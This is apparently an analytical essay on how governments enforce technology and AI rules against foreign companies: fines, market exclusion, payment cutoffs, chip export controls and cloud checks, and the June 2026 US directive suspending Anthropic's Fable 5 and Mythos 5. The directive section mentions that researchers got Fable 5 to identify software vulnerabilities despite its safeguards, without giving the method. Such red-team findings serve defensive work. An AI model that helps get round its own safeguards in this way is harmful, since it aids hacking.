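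The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, holding that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK and that a private company does not escape the law by serving foreign agencies. The fine did not become final, because the Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that the Upper Tribunal also gave Clearview permission on 19 December to appeal on jurisdiction.

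The Court of Appeal heard that appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026, and news reports had not mentioned a judgment by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three questions. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, and the second is whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients. The third is whether work for foreign states falls outside the law even if the answer to the second is yes. An AI developer that sells only to a foreign army or police force could also argue that its work falls outside the law.

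Clearview also argued that the deletion order would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. If so, it has good reason to keep fighting whatever the size of the fine. Even if the Commissioner wins on every point, he will still have a British fine against a company whose assets are in the United States.

American claimants have got further against Clearview, because their courts have power over the company. In 2025 it settled a privacy lawsuit by giving the claimants a 23 per cent stake, worth about $52 million on a valuation from January 2024. They receive money only after a stock market listing or a liquidation event such as a sale or bankruptcy. The attorneys general of 22 states objected that the claimants might end up with nothing.

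In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with prosecutors in Austria, where certain data protection violations are crimes. Unlike a regulator's fine, a criminal case can lead to arrest, and prosecutors can ask other EU countries for help, so the managers would be at risk whenever they visited Europe. But a complaint is only a request to prosecute. The Austrian offence carries at most a year in prison, and the United States is unlikely to extradite anyone for conduct that is not generally a crime there.

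### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has a similar problem with 4chan, an American message board that hosts pornography and other extreme material. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires sites with users in Britain to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering information requests. In March 2026 it added three fines totalling £520,000, mostly for having no age checks. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reports that the company refused to pay. When Ofcom repeated its demand in July, 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

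4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights. District Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. The forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*.

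The judge also explained that the forums could defend themselves if Ofcom tried to enforce a judgment in the United States, which it would probably have to do because both forums say they have no presence abroad. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes two reasons the judge gave for thinking they might succeed. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they do not have to enforce foreign penal judgments even when they raise no constitutional issue.

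Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the judge's remarks do not bind later courts. For AI, the penal rule matters more than the constitutional defence. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities restricts speech much less directly than a rule about what a forum may show, so the constitutional defence may fail, but the penal rule applies to fines for breaching either.

Few of the other companies that Ofcom has fined have paid either. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2 per cent of the total. Ofcom had mostly targeted small overseas services that it considered risky. Some had incorporated in places where company registers reveal little about the owners.

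Ofcom has changed the behaviour of the companies it fined more often than it has collected the fines. LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that of the nine companies that had not paid, two had introduced effective age checks, four had blocked visitors from the UK, and three remained available with the risks unaddressed. She gave a slightly better count later that month in LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*, saying that nine of the 11 had either adopted protections or left the UK.

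These figures do not prove that the fines caused the changes, because a pornography site may also worry that a court will block it or its card processor will drop it. Still, a company that ignores a fine may obey the rule behind it. Byrne calls Dawes's evidence an admission of defeat because Dawes accepted that foreign courts might stop Ofcom from recovering some of the fines. In the same answer, Dawes said the real test was whether companies had done what Ofcom wanted. By that test, Ofcom has failed with 4chan but succeeded with most of the others.

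Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* reports that by early December 2026 Ofcom had fined four more pornography providers a total of £875,000, and that all their sites had blocked British users.

### A representative who can receive orders

Article 54 of the AI Act is meant to avoid the delivery problem that regulators had with Clearview. It requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and gives them to the AI Office on request. The Office can send its orders to the representative instead of the provider. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why.

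A local representative gives officials someone to write to and documents they can reach. It does not give them much money to seize, because Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which sets the fines for model providers, does not mention representatives. Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, a foreign platform's representative can be held liable for the platform's breaches. A similar rule for AI would make representatives more careful about whom they work for, and they would probably demand a deposit from risky clients.

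Article 54 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence with their weights and technical details public, unless they pose systemic risk. A foreign laboratory can therefore publish a smaller open-weight model without appointing a representative in the EU.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires a foreign AI company to appoint a domestic agent if it is large enough, for example if it has a million daily users in Korea. If the agent breaches its duties under the Act, the law treats the breach as the company's own. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that wants to stay in Korea will probably appoint an agent anyway, because agents are cheap, but one that intends to ignore Korean law can ignore this requirement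 too, as Clearview ignored the European one.

### Removing the product from the market

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) dates these powers to 2 August 2026. Before using them, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

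If a provider with no assets in Europe refuses to withdraw its model, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 of the Act, but would also have trouble collecting the fine. To remove the model without the provider's help, the Commission needs a company in Europe to act, such as an app store, a cloud marketplace or an internet provider. EU product safety law lets national authorities order restrictions on access to a website if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. This power applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, but Article 93 contains no equivalent for the underlying model.

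Internet providers can block a site by refusing to look up its address or dropping traffic to its servers. Users can get around either block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* cites Ofcom data showing that VPN use in the UK almost doubled after the Online Safety Act took effect. A block may still cost a developer much of its income, because casual users go elsewhere and a business is unlikely to build a product on a service it can reach only through a VPN.

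### The Grok images

The scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, allows a comparison between blocking and slower legal action. In December 2025 users discovered that Grok would "undress" people in uploaded photographs. It was soon producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, some of children.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists other governments' responses: an Ofcom investigation, a French raid on the Paris offices of X (the social network that hosts Grok), a European Commission order to preserve documents, and a cease-and-desist letter from California's attorney general. These authorities had an advantage that Ofcom lacks against 4chan, since X has staff and offices in Europe. They still had to collect evidence and let the company respond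 before they could punish it.

In mid-January xAI said it would stop Grok from making such images of real people in places where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block later that month, and Indonesia followed on 1 February on condition that xAI kept its promises. The two governments used access to their markets to get a specific change within about three weeks.

But the blocks probably weren't the only cause of the outcome. California and the UK, which both matter more to xAI's business, were threatening action during the same days. Blocking also shut out everyone in Indonesia and Malaysia who used Grok for harmless purposes, which a court order against one feature would have avoided.

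Just Security argues that the response failed because xAI did only the minimum, country by country. Whether that counts as failure depends on what a government wants. If Malaysia wanted to stop people in Malaysia from making these images, a local restriction mostly achieved that, though users elsewhere could still make images of Malaysians. A local restriction would be almost useless for a model that helps people engineer a pathogen, because someone could use the model in a country with no restriction and the disease would still cross the border.

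### Payment companies

A state can also order intermediaries to stop serving the target. Ofcom, for example, can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a site. The best evidence that payments are a weak point comes from *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011), which examined which of the services behind junk email would be hardest for the sellers to replace.

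The researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. Automated browsers visited the sites, and the researchers grouped those that sold medicines, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software by the sales organisation behind them. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, of which 76 were authorised and 56 went through completely. The card issuer told them which bank had received each payment.

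Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Sellers could replace web addresses and servers much more easily than banks. They could register a new address in minutes for a few dollars, but a new merchant account meant finding a willing bank, paying fees and waiting for approval. The researchers suggested that the banks that issue cards to Western customers could refuse certain payments to those merchant banks.

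The 95 per cent is a share of spam, not of sales revenue, and it rests on a few dozen completed purchases. *Priceless* (2012), a later study by McCoy and colleagues, examined what happened when brand owners complained to the card networks. Many sellers lost their accounts, and some gave up. Others looked for new banks and began to screen their customers for test buyers.

Online gambling shows that this can also work against large companies. PartyGaming, based in Gibraltar, earned most of its money from American players. In October 2006 a new US law made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept payments for illegal online bets, and required banks and card companies to have procedures for blocking those payments. PartyGaming stopped taking bets from the United States the day the president signed the law. In 2009 it agreed to pay $105 million to settle with American prosecutors, although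 it had no business left in the country.

The United States had unusual leverage because Visa and Mastercard are American. Cutting off card payments would hurt an AI developer that relies on monthly subscriptions, especially if a state with a large financial centre took part. It would do much less to a laboratory that is funded by investors or a government and earns nothing from its models. Large business customers can also pay by bank transfer, and some users can pay by cryptocurrency.

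British law makes such orders slow to obtain. Ofcom says in its letter that it can seek one only while a site is breaking its duties, and that an unpaid fine alone is not grounds for one. A site can therefore break the law for months, block British visitors when Ofcom acts, and leave the fine unpaid. Ofcom also needs almost as much evidence for an emergency order as for a permanent one. It has suggested that Parliament allow orders for unpaid fines, lower the threshold for emergency orders, and make clear that a single order can cover copies of a blocked site.

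### Managers who travel

A company with no assets in the enforcing state may still have managers who want to visit. In July 2006 US agents arrested David Carruthers, the chief executive of the gambling company BetOnSports, as he changed planes in Texas on his way from Britain to Costa Rica. The company was listed in London and took bets outside the United States, mostly from Americans. It soon stopped serving American customers and fired Carruthers. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 33 months in prison.

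The effect of arresting Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, is less clear. French police detained him at an airport near Paris in August 2024, partly because Telegram had not answered requests from investigators. A month later Telegram announced that it would give the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules to authorities who made a valid legal request. Durov said Telegram had already been doing this in most countries, but the timing suggests that the arrest made some difference.

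Regulators are considering milder versions of this. The Dutch data protection authority said in 2024 that it would examine whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. Under the Online Safety Act, a senior manager can be criminally liable if the company fails to answer Ofcom's requests for information. Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act* concludes from Ofcom's evidence to Parliament that the regulator has been seriously considering using its powers over managers.

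An AI law could use the same approach and punish a manager who refuses to produce a safety test or lies about its results. The offence would most affect executives who raise money, recruit or attend conferences abroad. The manager of a state-backed project could avoid arrest by staying at home, and a government that arrests foreign executives has to expect retaliation.

### Comparing a fine with exclusion

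Suppose a developer outside the EU has a worldwide turnover of €200 million and makes €20 million a year in profit from EU sales. Complying with the AI Act would cost it €5 million a year. The Commission has a 50% chance of detecting a breach. Because the developer has no assets in the EU, the chance of collecting a fine is only 10%, and even that is optimistic, judging by Ofcom's results so far.

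Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of €200 million is €6 million, so the maximum here is €15 million. The expected cost of the fine is:

0.5 × 0.1 × €15 million = €0.75 million

Exclusion from the EU market for a year does not require the Commission to collect anything. Its expected cost is:

0.5 × €20 million = €10 million

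| | Developer with EU sales | Developer with no EU sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | €5 million | €5 million |
| Expected cost of the maximum fine | €0.75 million | €0.75 million at most |
| Expected cost of a year's exclusion | €10 million | Nothing |

If it considered only money, the developer with EU sales would risk the fine but would comply to avoid exclusion. This depends on how well the exclusion works. If customers keep half of the sales going through VPNs and foreign subsidiaries, the expected cost of not complying falls to €5 million, the same as the cost of complying.

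The Commission could also make the fine easier to collect. If the EU required foreign developers to deposit €15 million before selling in the EU, the chance of collecting would rise to 100% and the expected fine would rise to €7.5 million, more than the cost of compliance.

A developer that earns little in the EU may prefer to leave. If its EU profit were €3 million, it would lose less by withdrawing than by spending €5 million on compliance. Several pornography sites seem to have made this choice in Britain. Withdrawal protects people in the EU from the product itself, but the developer can keep making and selling an untested model everywhere else.

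Neither exclusion from the EU market nor a fine works against a developer that has never sold anything there. The developer has no European profit to lose. The AI Act would probably not apply to it, and even if it did, the expected fine would be at most €0.75 million. A government that wants to influence such a developer has to find something the developer buys from abroad.

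## Cutting off chips, cloud services and models

In the 1960s Britain had a similar problem with radio stations on ships. The BBC had a legal monopoly on British radio and played little pop music. Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop in March 1964 from a ship anchored off the east coast, just outside British waters, and several competitors followed. The ships flew foreign flags, so British police could not board them. But the pirate stations needed fuel, food and spare parts from land, and much of their income came from British advertisers.

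In a Council of Europe agreement of January 1965, European governments promised to punish anyone who knowingly supplied an offshore broadcasting station, carried goods or people to it, or advertised on it. Britain put this into law with the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967, which set a maximum prison sentence of two years. The supply offences applied to people in Britain and to British subjects elsewhere, so Parliament did not have to claim power over foreigners on a foreign ship.

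Radio London, one of the most popular stations, closed on 14 August 1967, hours before the Act took effect, and by midnight only Caroline was left. It moved its office to Amsterdam and bought supplies in the Netherlands, which had not yet ratified the agreement. In March 1968 a Dutch company towed away both its ships over unpaid bills. Caroline returned in 1972. When the Netherlands introduced its own ban in 1974, the Dutch station Radio Veronica closed, but Caroline continued until 1990, with secret deliveries and long interruptions.

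The law quickly closed the stations that existed to make money. It had much less effect on one station whose owners were willing to lose money, and that station could get the supplies it needed from a single nearby country. The BBC also launched a pop station, Radio 1, six weeks after the Act took effect, which gave listeners less reason to miss the pirates. A frontier AI laboratory needs far more from outside than a radio ship does, including chips that very few factories can make.

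### How American law follows a chip

An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technology can go to foreign persons or places. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls for most commercial technology.

BIS classes the AI chips it controls mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The strictest class starts at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

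An exporter of such a chip has to check where it is going, who will use it and for what. If the country, the user or the use is on one of BIS's lists, the exporter must apply for a licence, which BIS can grant, refuse or grant with conditions.

The duty continues after the first sale. If a distributor in state B lawfully imports H100s, shipping them to China is a re-export, and selling them to another company in B is an in-country transfer. Either can require an American licence, even though the seller, the buyer and the chips are all outside the United States.

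The foreign direct product rule covers goods that have never been in the United States. It applies to a foreign-made chip if a factory made it directly with certain American technology, software or equipment and it is going to a listed destination or company. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, depends on American machines and design software, so it needs an American licence to send some of its products from Taiwan to China. TSMC has a strong reason to comply, because BIS could otherwise stop it from buying machines and spare parts.

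The United States used this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by nearly 30 per cent the following year, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand to escape the restrictions. In August 2023, about three years after the cutoff, Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip made in China, which partially replaced the supply it had lost.

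The Biden administration later tried to apply the same idea to models. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more under export control. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a new foreign direct product rule extended this control to certain weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. A laboratory in state B might then have needed an American licence to send its own model to state C because it had trained the model on such chips.

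The Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American measure to controlling what foreign laboratories do with their models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It remains unknown whether other governments would have accepted the rule.

### The chip rules at the end of 2026

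The United States began its main controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has revised them several times since (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). By the autumn of 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.

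These rules left a large gap. A company in Shanghai could not freely import the chips, but it could often rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia that had bought them lawfully.

BIS narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for a company based in a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models on such a company's behalf. If a data centre refuses to answer questions about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

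The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips (12,000,000 divided by 15,800). If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, they would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that rented 760 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres could finish the same run in about five weeks, but it would have to connect the sites, and the rule counts digitally linked sites as one.

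Data centres that already serve restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). If they fail, BIS can stop them from getting more American chips. This is a serious threat to a business that has to replace its hardware every few years, and BIS can carry it out without a foreign court's help.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments.

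These restrictions do not depend on how safely a laboratory works. BIS (2026) describes their aim as protecting American national security, and they apply according to where the customer is headquartered. A laboratory based in Shanghai therefore needs a licence even if it is more careful than one based in Paris, which does not need one. American policy towards China has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

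### How many chips are smuggled

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in 2025. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked largely from press reports about smuggling networks. The range is wide partly because any such estimate has to allow for unreported deals and for multiple reports of the same deal.

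The Financial Times used a different method in July 2025, examining sales contracts and company filings and interviewing people involved in the trade. It concluded that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months despite the controls. If each chip cost about $60,000, including its share of a server, that was roughly 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at that rate. The annual figure falls within Grunewald and Fist's range, but it covers a different year and only the sales the reporters could trace.

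Even the lowest figure matters, because ten thousand H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and a laboratory that wants a large cluster has to assemble it from small lots, pay more for each chip and do without the manufacturer's support. Smuggling on this scale probably allows some laboratories to train dangerous models, though they will probably find it hard to keep up with competitors that can buy chips openly.

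Smugglers often use a company in a third country that appears to be the real customer. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that several federal agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a list of companies suspected of smuggling American technology to China. *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified May warning about Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over the resulting scandal in November, a few days before BIS released the new chip rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. If the senator's account is right, the government had the information it needed for six months without acting on it.

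Chip factories can be deceived in the same way. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another customer. American rules now require factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless its designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise. The November rule leaves factories fewer ways to show this.

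Members of Congress have proposed further measures. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to regulate foreigners' use of controlled American technology over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was still pending at the end of June. In November, BIS worked around its lack of clear authority by regulating the sale of chips to a data centre instead of the customer's access to them.

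### Cloud providers as enforcers

A cloud provider can immediately cut off a laboratory that rents its computing power, whereas a laboratory with its own chips can keep using them for years after an export ban. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should give cloud providers some of the duties that banks and airlines already have. Banks must check who their customers are, keep records and block suspicious payments. Airlines must identify passengers and refuse to board some of them.

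A coalition could apply this to AI safety by requiring every cloud provider on its territory to verify the identity and ultimate owner of any customer that rents more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. The provider would add up the customer's computing use from billing records. When the total reached, say, half of 10²⁵ operations, the provider would ask for a certificate that an approved evaluator had reviewed the customer's testing plans. A customer that did not produce one before reaching 10²⁵ operations would lose access, and the provider would report this to the regulator.

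The certificate has to come from someone other than the provider. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider cannot check whether a customer ran a particular safety test without access to the customer's code and data. They hope that "confidential computing", which lets a customer prove something about a program without revealing it, will eventually allow this check without that access.

The United States came close to requiring the first of these steps. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a very powerful model, initially defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department proposed rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

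The November 2026 chip rule indirectly restores some of these checks. Data centres now have to find out who owns their large customers, because their suppliers need that information before they can ship chips. But the rule does not require a data centre to find out what a customer is training or to report it to anyone. A laboratory in an unregulated jurisdiction outside the restricted countries can still rent as much computing power as it can pay for.

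Cloud providers also have mixed motives. Many, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do. A provider might be slow to cut off a company it partly owns and quick to cut off a competitor. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies computing power to itself, because otherwise the largest developers would escape them.

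A laboratory that loses its cloud account in Ireland can open one in a country with no such restrictions, perhaps within weeks. Heim and colleagues therefore consider it essential that many countries adopt such rules. Broad adoption is more realistic for rules on very large training runs, which few data centres can handle, than for rules on running a finished model, which thousands can.

### The June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable

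Governments can also cut off access to a model itself. The United States first did this in June 2026, with two models from the American developer Anthropic.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that wanted to find and fix weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report reached the government.

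At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that the withdrawal took a matter of hours.

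The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

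The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground had ever supported a licence requirement for every foreigner.

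People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act suggests that many members of Congress agreed, since BIS would hardly need the bill if it could already control remote access. Rozenshtein thinks the government could argue that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. Even then, the government would have to explain why it banned every answer to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

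America's allies learned of the ban just before a G7 meeting in Evian, France. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. On 15 June, representatives of several G7 countries asked the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a scheme to give access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that they reached no agreement.

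President Macron of France welcomed America's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He promised more money for French AI companies in case international cooperation failed. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians from rival parties in France and the Netherlands who called for Europe to have its own AI.

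The United States lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. All the organisations that regained access were American. On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its partners abroad.

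In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about serious weaknesses.

The directive worked far faster than any of the fines against Clearview or 4chan. Within hours of a single letter, users in every country lost access to the product, and Anthropic changed its safeguards in less than three weeks. But Anthropic could not have ignored the order, because its offices, staff and most of its assets were in the United States. A letter to a laboratory in Shanghai or in an unregulated jurisdiction would not have had the same effect.

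It is also unclear how much the public gained from the ban. Anthropic tested other models on the same task and found that all of them could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report. They included Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, over which the Commerce Department had no power. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, the ban denied foreigners help from Fable that they could get elsewhere, and it may have sent some of them to Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 for a million tokens of output (roughly, pieces of words), compared with $50 for Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026).

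A ban like this could put pressure on a foreign laboratory that uses the American model in its own work. If its engineers rely on Fable to write code, they will work more slowly until they switch to something else. That is a much smaller loss than losing access to the chips they need for training.

### When cutting off supplies works

The cases suggest that a cutoff works only if the target depends on few suppliers, replacing them would take a long time, the enforcer can track the goods, and the suppliers' governments agree to the cutoff.

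| Supply | Suppliers | Time to replace | Can the enforcer follow it? | Do the suppliers' states agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies and advertising for pirate radio | Many, but mostly in nearby countries | Days for fuel, longer for advertisers | Advertisements yes, deliveries by night no | Only after the Netherlands joined in 1974 |
| Advanced AI chips | Very few | Years | Partly, because of smuggling | Mostly, on China |
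| Cloud computing | Dozens | Weeks for most customers | Yes, if providers check who owns the customer | No common rules |
| Use of a closed model | A handful of leading developers | Days or weeks | Accounts yes, nationalities poorly | No |

The number of suppliers matters partly because each one's government has to be persuaded. If each government has an 80 per cent chance of joining and decides independently, the chance that all of them join is about 51 per cent with three countries (0.8³) and about 11 per cent with ten. But governments influence one another, so American pressure can improve these odds. Cutting off supply can also hurt the target even if one small supplier stays out.

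Chips come closest to meeting the conditions because so few companies can make them or the machines used to produce them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has kept these machines from China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls on other chipmaking equipment. These governments were worried about China's military, and they might not agree to cut off a laboratory in a friendly country for skipping a safety test.

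Governments that agree on export controls still need to watch their own companies. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies, including Japan and Norway, coordinated their controls on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Western governments discovered the sale only after an insider reported it, when the machines were already in use.

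Goods that anyone can copy are the hardest to track. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon in the 1990s and restricted its export. The methods spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely abandoned the controls by 2000. The weights of an open model would spread the same way, and a ban on a closed model works only as long as nobody steals or reproduces the model.

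Countries can replace a foreign supplier they depend on, though it may take many years. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe how the United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an older one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe began its system, Galileo, in the late 1990s but did not offer the first services until 2016. A supply cut can therefore give an enforcer years of leverage over a target, but each use gives other countries another reason to find a different supplier.

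The target also has to know how to get its supplies back. Anthropic could see which weakness the government wanted fixed, and it had both models back in some form within three weeks. The November chip rule gives a laboratory in Shanghai no such route, because it applies to companies headquartered in China however carefully they test their models. A coalition that wanted to use chips for safety could instead let a laboratory in any country buy or rent chips above a set amount once an approved evaluator had certified its tests. Suppliers and data centres could build on the ownership checks the November rule already requires.

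## Getting the host state to regulate

An enforcer can also press the host state to supervise the laboratory, instead of acting against the laboratory directly. The host government can inspect, give orders and collect fines on its own territory, which outsiders generally cannot do.

One local regulator also replaces many foreign investigations. If 20 governments each wanted to check the 15 laboratories in state B, they would have to open 300 investigations. A regulator in B that the other governments trusted would need to open only 15. It could also regulate laboratories with no foreign customers or assets, where foreign governments have little leverage.

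The approach has two obvious weaknesses. B's government may pass a law and never enforce it, and pressure on a whole country hurts its careful firms along with the careless ones.

### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed proposal of this kind, an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms. To be certified, a state would have to adopt agreed safety rules and show that it can enforce them. The scheme would exclude military and intelligence systems.

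The host state could require three licences: one for each model trained with more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10²⁴ operations), one for firms that train such models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Trade restrictions would give states a reason to seek certification. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips and other inputs.

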